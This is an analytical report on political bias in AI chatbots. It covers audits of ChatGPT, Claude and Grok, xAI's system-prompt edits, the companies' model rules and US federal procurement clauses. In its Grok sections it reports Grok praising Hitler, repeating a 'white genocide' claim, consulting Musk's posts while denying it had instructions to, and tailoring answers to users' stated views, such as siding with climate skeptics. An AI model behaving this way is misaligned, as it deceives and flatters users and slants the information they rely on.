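Anthropic's test grades one reply to one short prompt. Khetan and Khetan, who built the PoliticsBench role-play test, argue that such tests overlook patterns of framing and consistency that appear only over several turns. Anthropic's results on a related subject, election misuse, suggest that single-turn and multi-turn scores can differ widely. Mythos 5.1 responded properly to 99.67 percent of single harmful requests but in only 90 percent of longer test conversations. The system card gives no multi-turn score for even-handedness, so readers can't tell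 whether the model's 98.3 percent score would hold when a user keeps pressing.

Company tests also leave out what a chatbot remembers about its users. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton study of 160 ChatGPT users in five states in the last days before the midterms. Each participant asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored each answer's slant from −3 (toward the Democrats) to +3 (toward the Republicans). Neither model was told which memory setting had produced an answer.

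With memory on, answers moved toward the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Two answers to the same participant also differed by about 0.1 points more on the seven-point scale when memory was on for only one of them than when it was off for both. When participants asked for voting advice, the judges found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized. These results are preliminary, and an average can hide larger shifts for a few people. But they suggest that answers shift toward the user's politics much less in real accounts than when a test prompt states the user's party, and far too little to explain the gap between OpenAI's estimate and outside tests.

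### Less than 0.01 percent and 80 percent

Eight months after OpenAI published its estimate, Schaul reported that the company's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers to the *Washington Post*'s questions, which is 8,000 times the rate OpenAI had estimated.

The audits differ most in their denominators. OpenAI divided by all responses, including recipes and computer code, while the *Post* divided by 30 political questions. OpenAI's post gives no figure for how much of its traffic is political, but Anthropic has published figures for Claude. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week, and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives the share on Election Day. If ChatGPT's traffic were similar and all its biased responses fell within one kind of conversation, dividing OpenAI's 0.01 percent by that kind's share of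 traffic would give the highest rate of bias in those conversations that the estimate allows.

| Kind of conversation | Share of US Claude.ai conversations | Highest rate of bias that fits OpenAI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Politics in general, on Election Day | 10% | 0.1% |
| Politics in general, in the sampled week | 5.75% | 0.17% |
| Elections or voting, in the sampled week | 0.51% | 2% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for, in the sampled week | 0.01% | 100% |

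If only political conversations are counted, OpenAI's figure is about 17 times higher but still far below 80 percent. But most political conversations are requests for information, such as where a candidate stands, while the *Post* asked about policies in a way that invited a verdict. If ChatGPT's users asked such questions as rarely as Claude's users ask how to vote, ChatGPT could give one-sided answers to 80 percent of them without exceeding OpenAI's estimate. People probably ask them more often than that, so the difference in which conversations are counted may explain a large part of the gap, but probably not all.

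The *Post* also tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, while OpenAI's evaluation covered models up to GPT-5. This is unlikely to be the main reason their results differ, because there was a similar disagreement over the older o3. Americans who rated o3's answers to the questions that the *Post* later used saw a left-wing slant on 27 of 30 topics, while OpenAI gave o3 a bias score of only 0.138.

Answer length matters more, because OpenAI aimed to test ChatGPT as people normally use it, without the *Post*'s 30-word limit. When the LessWrong rerun dropped that limit and the *Post*'s other instructions, the share of GPT-5.5's answers to these questions that gave only the left's arguments fell, but it was still 34 percent.

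The two definitions of bias are more similar than the results suggest. When the *Post* asked OpenAI's model about *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on corporate election spending, the response was that the decision should be overturned. An answer with only the arguments for overturning it would also count as asymmetric coverage under OpenAI's definition. But OpenAI's evaluation may contain few questions of this type, since only one of the ten sample prompts in its post asks what anybody should do. OpenAI also excluded web search, so the evaluation doesn't cover complaints about which news outlets ChatGPT cites.

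OpenAI's main score is also an average of severity, whereas the *Post* counted answers. A model that scored 0.5 for bias on one prompt in five and 0 on the rest would average 0.1, about the same as GPT-4o. A model can therefore have a low average and still give many noticeably slanted answers. OpenAI could clear up much of the dispute by running the *Post*'s questions through its own grader and publishing the share of political responses that fail, with the direction of each failure.

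Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 percent of its answers to the *Post*, while Claude models released before and after it scored about 95 percent or more for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. Another reason for the difference is that Anthropic's grader compares how helpful two replies are, not which positions they take. Even in the pairs that ask for an opinion, a model could pass by giving both users the same left-leaning view with equal care. A 99 percent score therefore doesn't show that a conservative is wrong to object to the positions Claude takes when asked directly.

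## Grok, labelled left-leaning and right-leaning by different tests

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, launched Grok in 2023, and Musk has promoted it as an "anti-woke" chatbot. Since then, conservatives, including Musk, have objected to its left-leaning answers, while critics have accused it of giving right-wing and even extremist answers. Audits have placed it on both sides of center. xAI has published Grok's system prompts and changed them often, so outsiders can test what some of the changes did.

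### Complaints and corrections

Around the 2024 presidential election, Sam Altman asked Grok whether Donald Trump or Kamala Harris would make the better president. Grok chose Harris. Altman shared the answer to suggest that Musk's chatbot was the left-wing one, as Tangermann reported in *Sam Altman Points Out That Elon Musk’s “Anti-Woke” Grok AI Seems to …*.

The opposite complaint followed in February 2025, when Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Trump spread misinformation. xAI said an employee had changed the system prompt without approval, Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*. In May another employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled the instruction.

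In June a user on X complained that Grok had described right-wing violence in America as deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By July 6 Grok's prompt encouraged "politically incorrect" answers. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quoted another new instruction, to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Users soon complained that Grok had moved right. At least one said it had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation and called electing more Democrats "detrimental". Within days Grok had also praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction, but restored it on July 15.

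That month, users also noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering. SpaceDaily reported that it looked up Musk's posts first when asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. It did this for only some questions in tests by the news agency AFP, and it denied having instructions to do so. xAI appears to have removed the behavior with a later prompt update, according to AI News' *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions*.

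Conservatives still found left-leaning answers. In November 2025, a writer for the conservative site PJ Media (2025) asked Grok how to vote on Proposition 50, California's response to a new congressional map in Texas that could favor Republicans. Grok recommended "YES", the Democrats' position, and described its reasoning as truth-seeking and nonpartisan.

### What the prompt changes did

The *New York Times* tested the effect of the 2025 changes with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. Its reporters gave Grok the system prompts that xAI had used at different times and compared the answers. According to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), more than half of the answers had moved right by July 11, particularly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

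The table shows three of the changes. The second comes from WBUR (2025), which reported that Musk disliked the original answer and promised to "fix that by morning".

| Subject | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the left or the right has been more violent since 2016 | Declined to say (May 16 prompt) | The left, by number of incidents (July 6 prompt) |
| The greatest threat to Western civilization | Misinformation and disinformation | Low fertility rates |
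| The number of genders | "Potentially infinite" (July 8) | Two (July 11) |

Grok's answers moved to the right unevenly. Just after the MechaHitler posts, an update moved them sharply left, and xAI reversed that shift within days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*. A conservative who asked Grok about gender on July 8 and a progressive who asked on July 11 could both have complained accurately about its answers.

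Because the reporters swapped the prompts themselves, their test is good evidence that the instructions shifted the answers. The version xAI sold to businesses, which lacked these instructions, also gave much more neutral answers. Outsiders may be able to detect such changes even when a company doesn't announce them. *Don't Change My View* (2025) rewrote Grok 4's published prompt to favor a conservative Christian worldview, and its auditing method appeared to work on the rewritten version.

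It is less clear who wanted each change. The Decoder attributes the public version's slant to deliberate editorial choices. The fertility answer fits that account, since Musk promised a fix and Grok then gave an answer that matched one of his own concerns. But Quiroz-Gutierrez found it unclear whether Musk was driving the changes, and two of that year's most criticized instructions reportedly came from employees acting alone. Molloy's charge that Musk is the owner "who's been caught" is therefore well supported if it refers to his company, but less so if it refers to his personal orders.

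### Six verdicts

| Test | Date | Version | Verdict on Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's public ratings, in Harrison | May 2025 | xAI's models combined | Second most left-slanted of eight companies |
| Their second round, in *AI’s Political Architecture* | Late summer 2025 | Grok | Most left-slanted of the major models |
| Anthropic | November 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% even-handed |
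| Khetan and Khetan (PoliticsBench) | March 2026 | Grok 4.1 | Right-leaning |
| The Star, on Forum AI's study | May 2026 | Apparently Grok 4.3 | Mainly right-leaning when biased |
| Schaul (*Washington Post*) | June 2026 | Grok 4.3 | Left-only answers more often than right-only ones |

Anthropic's result is compatible with all the others, because it concerns equal help for both sides, not the positions Grok takes.

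The public ratings seem to conflict with the *Times* test, because Americans rated Grok the most left-slanted major model soon after its public version had moved right. A likely explanation is that the rated answers were produced with a different system prompt from the public version's. Schaul notes that Westwood and colleagues used almost the same prompt as the *Post*, which asks for short, plain answers and contains none of xAI's instructions about the media or political correctness. Their ratings would therefore not reflect most of xAI's July changes. Anthropic, by contrast, tested Grok 4 with xAI's own prompt.

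The Decoder described the answers from Grok's business version as neutral because they resembled ChatGPT's and Gemini's, but Americans in the ratings study saw a strong left-wing slant in OpenAI's models. The same Grok answer could therefore count as neutral when compared with ChatGPT's but left-leaning when rated by these participants.

PoliticsBench's evidence that Grok leans right is weaker than its label suggests. Khetan and Khetan report three overall scores for Grok, −22.7, −17.84 and −7.81, on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The last is an average over 20 role-play scenarios with a standard deviation of 30.83. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −22 to +7, so it is not significantly different from zero.

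The traits behind the −17.84 show what made Grok look conservative. Each trait contributes its weight times its distance from 10:

- Moral certainty: −1 × (17.87 − 10) = −7.87
- Individual responsibility: −0.875 × (17.37 − 10) = −6.45
- Deference to authority: −1.125 × (5.60 − 10) = +4.95
- The other seven traits combined: −8.47

Moral certainty accounts for 44 percent of the total. A model that argued confidently for a left-wing policy would lose points for certainty too, so part of Grok's score reflects how confidently it argues rather than its politics. Grok was also one of the three judges, although the judges mostly agreed. The safer conclusion is that Grok was to the right of the other seven models, whose averages ranged from about 25 to 39.

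### Two tests of the same version

Forum AI found mainly right-leaning bias in Grok, while the *Post* found more left-leaning answers. A new release is unlikely to explain the difference, because they published their results about a month apart and apparently both tested Grok 4.3. But they counted different things. The *Post* counted all 30 of Grok's answers and found that 12 of them (40 percent) contained only the left's arguments. Forum AI reported the direction of bias only for answers that its AI judges had already failed for bias. Grok could lean left in many of the answers the judges passed and lean right in most of the ones they failed.

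The tests also asked different questions. The *Post* asked about long-running policy disputes, which a model can answer from its training. Forum AI asked about the news, where an answer depends more on the sources a chatbot finds. *The Star* reported that Grok cited state-controlled media in 44 percent of its answers about foreign policy, and that 52 percent of its answers about elections contained an error. These figures show how much the sources could matter, though they don't measure political lean. Nobody has published a test that gives Grok both sets of questions and scores them the same way, so the relative importance of these differences is unknown.

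The mix of issues on a test can alone change whether a model is labelled left-leaning or right-leaning. Suppose a model scores +0.4 (right) on every economic question and −0.4 (left) on every social one. Its average would be +0.13 on a test with 20 economic and 10 social questions, but −0.13 on a test with 10 economic and 20 social questions. The July 2025 results had roughly this pattern, with economic answers moving right and social ones moving left.

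The pattern was different a year later. In the *Post*'s test, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, although its answers leaned left more often overall. The Decoder noted that this matches Musk's position and suggested that someone had intervened on that topic. That is possible, but a match on one issue can't establish it. In PoliticsBench, none of the eight models supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools, so a model can give a right-leaning answer about gender without its owner intervening.

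### Asking Grok how to vote

In October 2026 progressives gained a new statistic from Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races. The prompt told them to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding", according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok 4.7 chose Republicans 92 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats 97 percent of the time.

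The headline of IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) uses the wrong denominator. Convovo asked Grok about each of the 479 races in its main sample three times, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026). Of Grok's 1,437 answers, 375 were refusals and 1,038 named a Democrat or a Republican. It named a Republican in 952, which is 92 percent of the 1,038 but 66 percent of all its answers. The lean is still large. Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, so it wasn't simply predicting the winner.

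Web search probably contributed to the result. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. They also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. Spektrum's *US-Zwischenwahlen* attributes the models' lean to their choice of sources and topics. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Because that test made both changes at once, it can't isolate the effect of search. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers noticed extra hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests, which could also have affected its choices.

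Someone who looked only at Grok's sources could reach a different verdict. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced the sources five models used when asked about the year's Senate races. They found that Grok drew heavily on the *New York Times*, one of the "legacy media" that Musk complains about. The results could also differ by how Grok is accessed. Convovo used the interface for software developers, while the Grok app declined to answer when asked the same question.

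### Sorting the complaints by cause

The best-established cause is that Grok itself changed over time. The *Times* test is evidence of this, and so is Timoneda's comparison of Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. The newer version no longer accommodated liberals on abortion, though the average score barely changed, from 5.10 to 4.72 out of 10, with refusals counted as 5. The experiment can't show whether xAI intended the change. Brookings also found that six of the seven chatbots it studied changed little as Washington's politics shifted, and Grok was the noticeable exception.

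Variation by issue is also well established, and on some issues Grok's answers depend on the user too. On climate change, Grok 4.3's answers averaged 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when the user had revealed nothing, but 6.78 for strong skeptics. Grok sided with skeptics outright in between 22 and 31 percent of its answers to them. Of the six systems Timoneda tested, only Grok also adjusted its answers about guns to users' stated views on abortion. A progressive and a conservative who complain about different topics, or about each other's chats, may therefore both describe Grok correctly.

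The evidence that these examples were chosen selectively is only suggestive. Altman ran a rival company and had a reason to share an answer that embarrassed Musk, while PJ Media had a reason to publicize a recommendation for a Democratic measure. Neither example shows how often Grok gave such answers, and either could be typical even if it was chosen selectively.

Different reference points affect some verdicts, but nobody has measured how many of the complaints they explain. Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, shows how they could produce opposite complaints. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) estimated, for each sentence in Grokipedia and Wikipedia, how likely its writer was to support conservatives or liberals. Of 572 biographies of Republican politicians, 89 percent were further right in Grokipedia, while 590 biographies of Democrats barely differed on average.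 Candidates in races where Musk's political committee had spent money showed no extra shift. These figures will look like favoritism toward Republicans to a progressive who regards Wikipedia as neutral, and like a correction to a conservative who thinks Wikipedia treats Republicans unfairly.

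## Who sets the political defaults now

xAI has shifted Grok's answers by editing its system prompt, but a prompt is only one of the ways a company sets a default. Companies also write general rules, reward chosen traits in training and decide how their products search. Since July 2025, the US government has set conditions of its own for the models it buys.

### From a written rule to an answer

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), some rules are absolute, such as those against contributing to catastrophic harm, but many are defaults that users and businesses can change. The model can adopt a casual tone if the user writes casually, but it should depart from objectivity only when explicitly instructed to.

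A model should therefore make a conservative argument when a user asks for one, but it shouldn't change its answer because a user mentions voting Republican. By this standard, much of the accommodation that researchers have measured in OpenAI's models is a fault. Törnberg and Schimmel's test sentence, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", is harder to judge because a model could take it as an explicit request.

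A written rule has no effect until the company trains or instructs a model to follow it. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behavior. Training can also teach habits that contradict the rules, or fail to cover unusual situations. A left-leaning answer from ChatGPT may therefore break OpenAI's policy.

Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude on a set of character traits, including answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. During training, replies closer to a trait earn a higher reward. In January 2026, the company published a constitution that describes the values it wants Claude to have. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, to produce practice material and to rank answers. Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior may still fall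 short of the constitution.

A system prompt is quicker to change than a trained habit. By November 2025 Anthropic had put its political rules into the system prompt for Claude.ai, its own chat service. It reported that prompts can make a substantial difference but are not foolproof. A business that builds its own product on Claude gets the trained habits without that prompt.

Rules for the model don't determine which pages it reads. At OpenAI, systems separate from the model find and select the sources for a web search, so a model could follow the objectivity rule perfectly and still summarize a one-sided set of articles.

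### Where the companies' rules diverge

OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will be "objective by default, with the user in control". Anthropic wants Claude to give opposing views "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". The two policies mostly agree. Under both, the model should not offer political opinions unless someone asks, and it should make the case for one side when a user wants it. Someone who asks whether to keep the death penalty should get arguments for and against from either chatbot.

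Anthropic and OpenAI differ more on loaded language. Suppose a user asks why the government tolerates "illegal aliens". Anthropic tells Claude to prefer neutral terms where possible, so Claude might write "immigrants without legal status" instead, which a conservative might take as a correction. OpenAI lets its models mirror the user's tone as long as the reasoning, coverage and facts stay neutral, and it treats scare quotes around the user's words as bias. ChatGPT might therefore repeat the phrase, which a progressive might take as agreement.

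Claude and ChatGPT could also respond differently to a request for a campaign advertisement. Anthropic has trained Claude not to produce rhetoric that could serve as political ads or propaganda. But it also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints, so Claude has to distinguish a persuasive essay from an ad. ChatGPT has less reason to refuse, because OpenAI's absolute rules mainly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm and lawbreaking. OpenAI's usage policies may still restrict what people do with the result. These are predictions from the companies' documents, and the models may behave differently.

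Both companies let business customers choose a different default. A conservative magazine could build a conservative assistant on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't require such customers to follow its even-handedness rules. OpenAI lets businesses override its objectivity default with an explicit instruction. It has promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that promise doesn't cover other companies' products or a lean that comes from training. Two websites could therefore give the same model opposite political instructions, and their visitors could accurately report opposite biases.

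Google told Fox News that it designs Gemini to favor no ideology or candidate. That is close to OpenAI's position, but it is too general to settle cases like the loaded phrase or the ad. Meta's older Llama 4 model came with a system prompt, which Anthropic used when it compared models. A system prompt shows the company's instructions to the model but not what the company rewarded in training.

In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased, the clearest departure from the other companies' rules. If a user had asked for a summary of newspapers' opinions of a new tariff, the instruction would have given Grok a reason to discount those opinions. Neither OpenAI's objectivity rule nor Anthropic's list of political behaviors singles out the press this way.

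### What the federal rules require

The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) contains the text of President Trump's July order. That December, the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies how to apply it. The Department of Energy and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, then wrote contract terms. The Department of Energy's terms appear in its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), and Will (2026) described the final wording of GSA's terms in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

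| Rule | Whom it binds | How it defines neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Order, July 2025 | Heads of federal agencies, when they buy language models | No manipulation in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI"; no intentional partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them |
| Budget office guidance, December 2025 | Federal agencies, which must put the principles into their contracts | The same, without the DEI example |
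| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Its contractors for AI systems, and their subcontractors | No systematic favor or disfavor toward any party, ideology or viewpoint by default |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Contractors that supply the government with products built on language models, and subcontractors that handle its data | No definition; "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity, and government tests for "unsolicited ideological content" |

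These rules don't apply to companies that sell only to the public. The order states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. It also requires models to be truthful, and it defines DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) broadly enough to cover concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism.

The order bans partisan judgments only when developers encode them intentionally. An accidental left lean from the training text would not violate that ban, although an agency could still argue that the model wasn't a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool. Vendors can also meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results. Read literally, the order seems to permit a deliberate slant if users can readily see it.

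OMB's December guidance requires agencies to request an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, resources for users, and a way to report bad answers from every AI vendor. Agencies may also request the results of political bias tests, depending on how they plan to use the model. A tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents might never need such a test. Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* described the guidance as an instruction to vendors to measure and disclose political bias, which is more than it requires. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

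The Energy Department does require its contractors to test for systematic political bias, using paired prompts where feasible. They must also pay to fix any problems the government finds. If they don't comply, the department can withhold payment or end the contract. These requirements do not cover the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run many of the department's sites.

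The Energy Department's definition concerns a model's default behavior, not its developer's intentions, so an accidental lean counts. The definition is also hard to reconcile with accuracy. A truthful answer that human activity is warming the climate puts one viewpoint at a disadvantage, which the clause forbids. Yet the clause also requires accurate answers, and it doesn't specify which requirement takes priority.

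GSA's terms went through two drafts before the final version. In March 2026 the agency proposed that contractors make "commercial efforts to ensure" that their models followed the order's principles. The June draft dropped "commercial efforts" and required contractors to "ensure" it, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) noted in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. It also let the government run unannounced tests and keep its benchmarks secret unless it used the results against a contractor. Many contractors resell or build on models they didn't train, and a trade group told GSA that such companies can't guarantee a model's neutrality, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

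The final clause dropped most of the disputed language, including the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. After a termination for cause, a contractor must now pay at most 25 percent of the affected order to remove a model. But the government can suspend a model at any time, and contractors must report any change that materially increases bias within seven days. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley, gives October 19, 2026, as the effective date and says formal rulemaking will follow.

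Officials have also put pressure on companies over their consumer chatbots, through actions such as Missouri's investigation and the Federal Trade Commission's threats. Those actions could affect what companies do, but neither is a neutrality rule like the ones above. GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* links the December guidance to a parallel White House effort on state AI regulation.

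### A buyer's demand or political pressure

The case for the rules is that a government serving people of every party shouldn't buy a chatbot that promotes one party. Any large customer can specify what it wants, and the order requires the budget office to let vendors comply in different ways. In an interview for Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that the government should test models for bias. A vendor might also satisfy the government by giving agencies a version with its own system prompt, which would leave everyone else's answers unchanged.

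Critics see Trump's order as a way for the government to influence lawful expression that it couldn't easily regulate directly. Companies often sell the same model to agencies and the public, so if a company changes its training to protect a federal contract, the change affects every user. Senator Markey feared this outcome when Trump signed the order.

McSherry objected to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" because it "could mean very different things to different people", and feared that officials could use it to reject companies over content the officials disliked. The order's description of DEI partly supports this objection. It treats systemic racism as part of an ideology and names no comparable ideology on the right, yet a chatbot might discuss systemic racism when accurately summarizing research on racial disparities in sentencing.

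Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that an official could still use GSA's final wording to try to coerce a vendor, but had less room to do so than under the drafts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, was glad that the "unbiased AI principles" were nearly all gone, because she considered them unworkable. GSA couldn't drop them entirely because the order still binds the agencies.

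The March draft challenged companies' control of their models more directly. It would have barred an AI system from refusing a request because of the vendor's own discretionary policies, but GSA removed that provision in June. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* noted that the draft followed the government's public break with Anthropic. That dispute concerned military uses of Claude rather than political slant.

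The published texts fit the buyer's reading better in one respect, since they cover only what the government purchases. The testing provisions are harder to defend because GSA's final clause allows assessments for "other factors determined by the Government", so a vendor may not know in advance what tests its model must pass. The order gives nobody a right to sue the government, so a company challenging it in court would need another legal basis, such as the Constitution.

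### Whether the defaults changed in response

Some of the companies' commitments to neutrality are older than the order. OpenAI listed "Assume an objective point of view" among the defaults in its first Model Spec, in 2024. Anthropic was already rewarding Claude for political restraint that year, and it began reporting political bias assessments for its new models in February 2025.

OpenAI then published its bias evaluation in October 2025, and Anthropic published its test and announced the new prompt instructions in November. Fortune (2025) connected Anthropic's announcement with the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The timing fits that explanation but doesn't establish a motive. Anthropic's stated reason was that favoring one side fails to respect users' independence. A company with customers in both parties would also have a commercial reason to appear fair, whoever was president.

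The companies may have influenced the government too. A month after Anthropic released its paired-prompt test, the budget office gave "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a bias evaluation, and the Energy Department later put prompt pairs into its contract clause. Neither document credits Anthropic, so any influence is also an inference from timing.

The evidence that chatbots' answers changed is weaker than the evidence that documents changed. Grok was the only chatbot in the Brookings study that changed noticeably, and xAI made its best-known edits more than two weeks before the order.

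A better test would compare the answers of archived models from before and after the order to the same questions, and include models from a developer that doesn't sell to the US government. If only the federal vendors' models had moved right, the purchasing rules would be a more likely cause. Showing that a company changed its model to keep a contract would still require internal records or testimony from the people who made the decision.

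## Which arbiter roles a developer can defend

A developer can't stay out of these disputes by giving its chatbot no political default, because the chatbot has to respond somehow when a user raises a political subject. If it declines to answer, the developer has decided which questions count as political. If it lists several views, the developer has decided which views belong on the list and whether the question is open.

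*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no response avoids taking a position. Silence favors whichever side is already stronger, and the moderate view between left and right is also a political view. Even a commitment to neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject.

For example, in their experiment they wrote 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, turned them into opinion questions, and decided that a model should answer these directly. OpenAI's GPT-4o mostly treated these rights as settled, answering directly 64.6 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly treated them as open to debate, presenting several viewpoints in 68.8 percent of its answers and avoiding the question in another 16.7 percent. The percentages are rough, because GPT-4o labeled the answers and human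 checks of a small sample found 75 percent agreement.

### Power, legal right and legitimacy

A developer can have the *power* and the *legal right* to set a default without the default having *legitimacy*. It has the power because it controls the training, the system prompt and the search tools. It has the legal right if the government can't force it to choose a different default. The default is legitimate if people who dislike it still have good reason to accept the way the developer chose it.

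The main U.S. authority on the legal right is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws that limited large social media platforms' ability to remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But five justices also agreed that a platform makes protected expressive choices when it applies its own standards to a feed, much as a newspaper editor does. Under the precedents they relied on, an editor has this right whether or not the editing is fair.

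Chatbots fit this precedent imperfectly because they write text instead of arranging other people's posts. That makes an AI company look more like an author, as *AI's Political Architecture* points out, but nobody at the company chooses the individual sentences. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in her concurring opinion. She questioned whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decides what is hateful. If courts apply that reasoning to chatbots, a slant that a company deliberately wrote into a chatbot's instructions might get more protection than one the chatbot picked up by accident from its training text.

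Later rulings have not settled the matter. WUFT (2025) reported that in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". But Conway let the company, Character Technologies, assert its users' right to receive that output. The case later settled. In August 2026 a federal judge in California declined to block a state law restricting personalized feeds, finding that Google, Meta and TikTok had not shown a violation of their rights, according to Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which is hostile to the ruling, summarized it as protecting a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. If courts keep that distinction, a company's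 rule against certain answers might have more protection than its practice of tailoring answers to each user.

Lawyers disagree about how far the editor comparison goes. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that choosing training data and setting guardrails are editorial decisions, and that the public may receive information whether or not a human wrote it. Barthold has since joined NetChoice, the trade association that challenged the Florida and Texas laws. At a September panel transcribed by NetCaucus (2026), Barthold said that even deciding how strongly a chatbot pushes back against a mistaken user is expressive. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said on the same panel that some of the things developers do are expressive, "but a lot of them are not".

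Mei (2026) objects to the doctrine itself, arguing that the Supreme Court has moved since the 1970s from protecting the free circulation of information to protecting editors' autonomy, and risks detaching the First Amendment from its democratic purposes. Even if the Court is right about the law, *Moody* limits only what the government may do, and a newspaper's legal right to be unfair doesn't give readers a reason to think it is fair.

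### One question and five answers

"Should states require photo identification to vote?" is a useful test because it mixes facts and values. The factual parts include how often people impersonate other voters, how many eligible citizens lack an accepted ID, and whether ID laws reduce turnout. Known cases of impersonation at American polling places are extremely rare. The economists Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons compared states with and without strict ID laws from 2008 to 2018 and found no significant effect on turnout, overall or for any racial group. They also found no effect on fraud.

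These findings are inconvenient for both sides. A true answer will still favor opponents of ID laws if it mentions only how rare impersonation is, or supporters if it mentions only the turnout result.

People who accept the same evidence can still disagree about voter ID laws. Suppose everyone agreed that a law would stop ten fraudulent votes and keep 1,000 eligible people from voting. An opponent could say that the law does a hundred times more harm than good. A supporter could reply that the 1,000 people had a fair chance to get an ID, and that a state may require one to make elections more secure. Turnout studies can't settle this disagreement. The law's details also matter, since some states let voters without ID sign a sworn statement instead, and a state can make IDs free.

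A developer could take at least five roles when its chatbot answers this question. The answers in the table are invented.

| Role | How a defensible answer might begin |
|---|---|
| Editor with an open viewpoint | "Yes, if the ID is free. This assistant argues from a conservative perspective." |
| Referee | "Supporters want to protect confidence in elections. Opponents don't want eligible citizens to lose their vote." |
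| Expert | "Impersonation is very rare, and a large study found no significant drop in turnout from strict ID laws." |
| Agent of the user | "You asked for the best case against the law for your letter to the legislature. Here is a draft." |
| Delegate of the public | "Under rules that a citizens' panel approved, this assistant sets out the main positions without choosing one." |

### The editor

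A developer that acts as an editor treats its chatbot as a publication with a point of view. Gab does this when it advertises Arya's conservative values. The justification is the same as for a political magazine: the company is free to express itself, and readers who know its politics can allow for them or go elsewhere.

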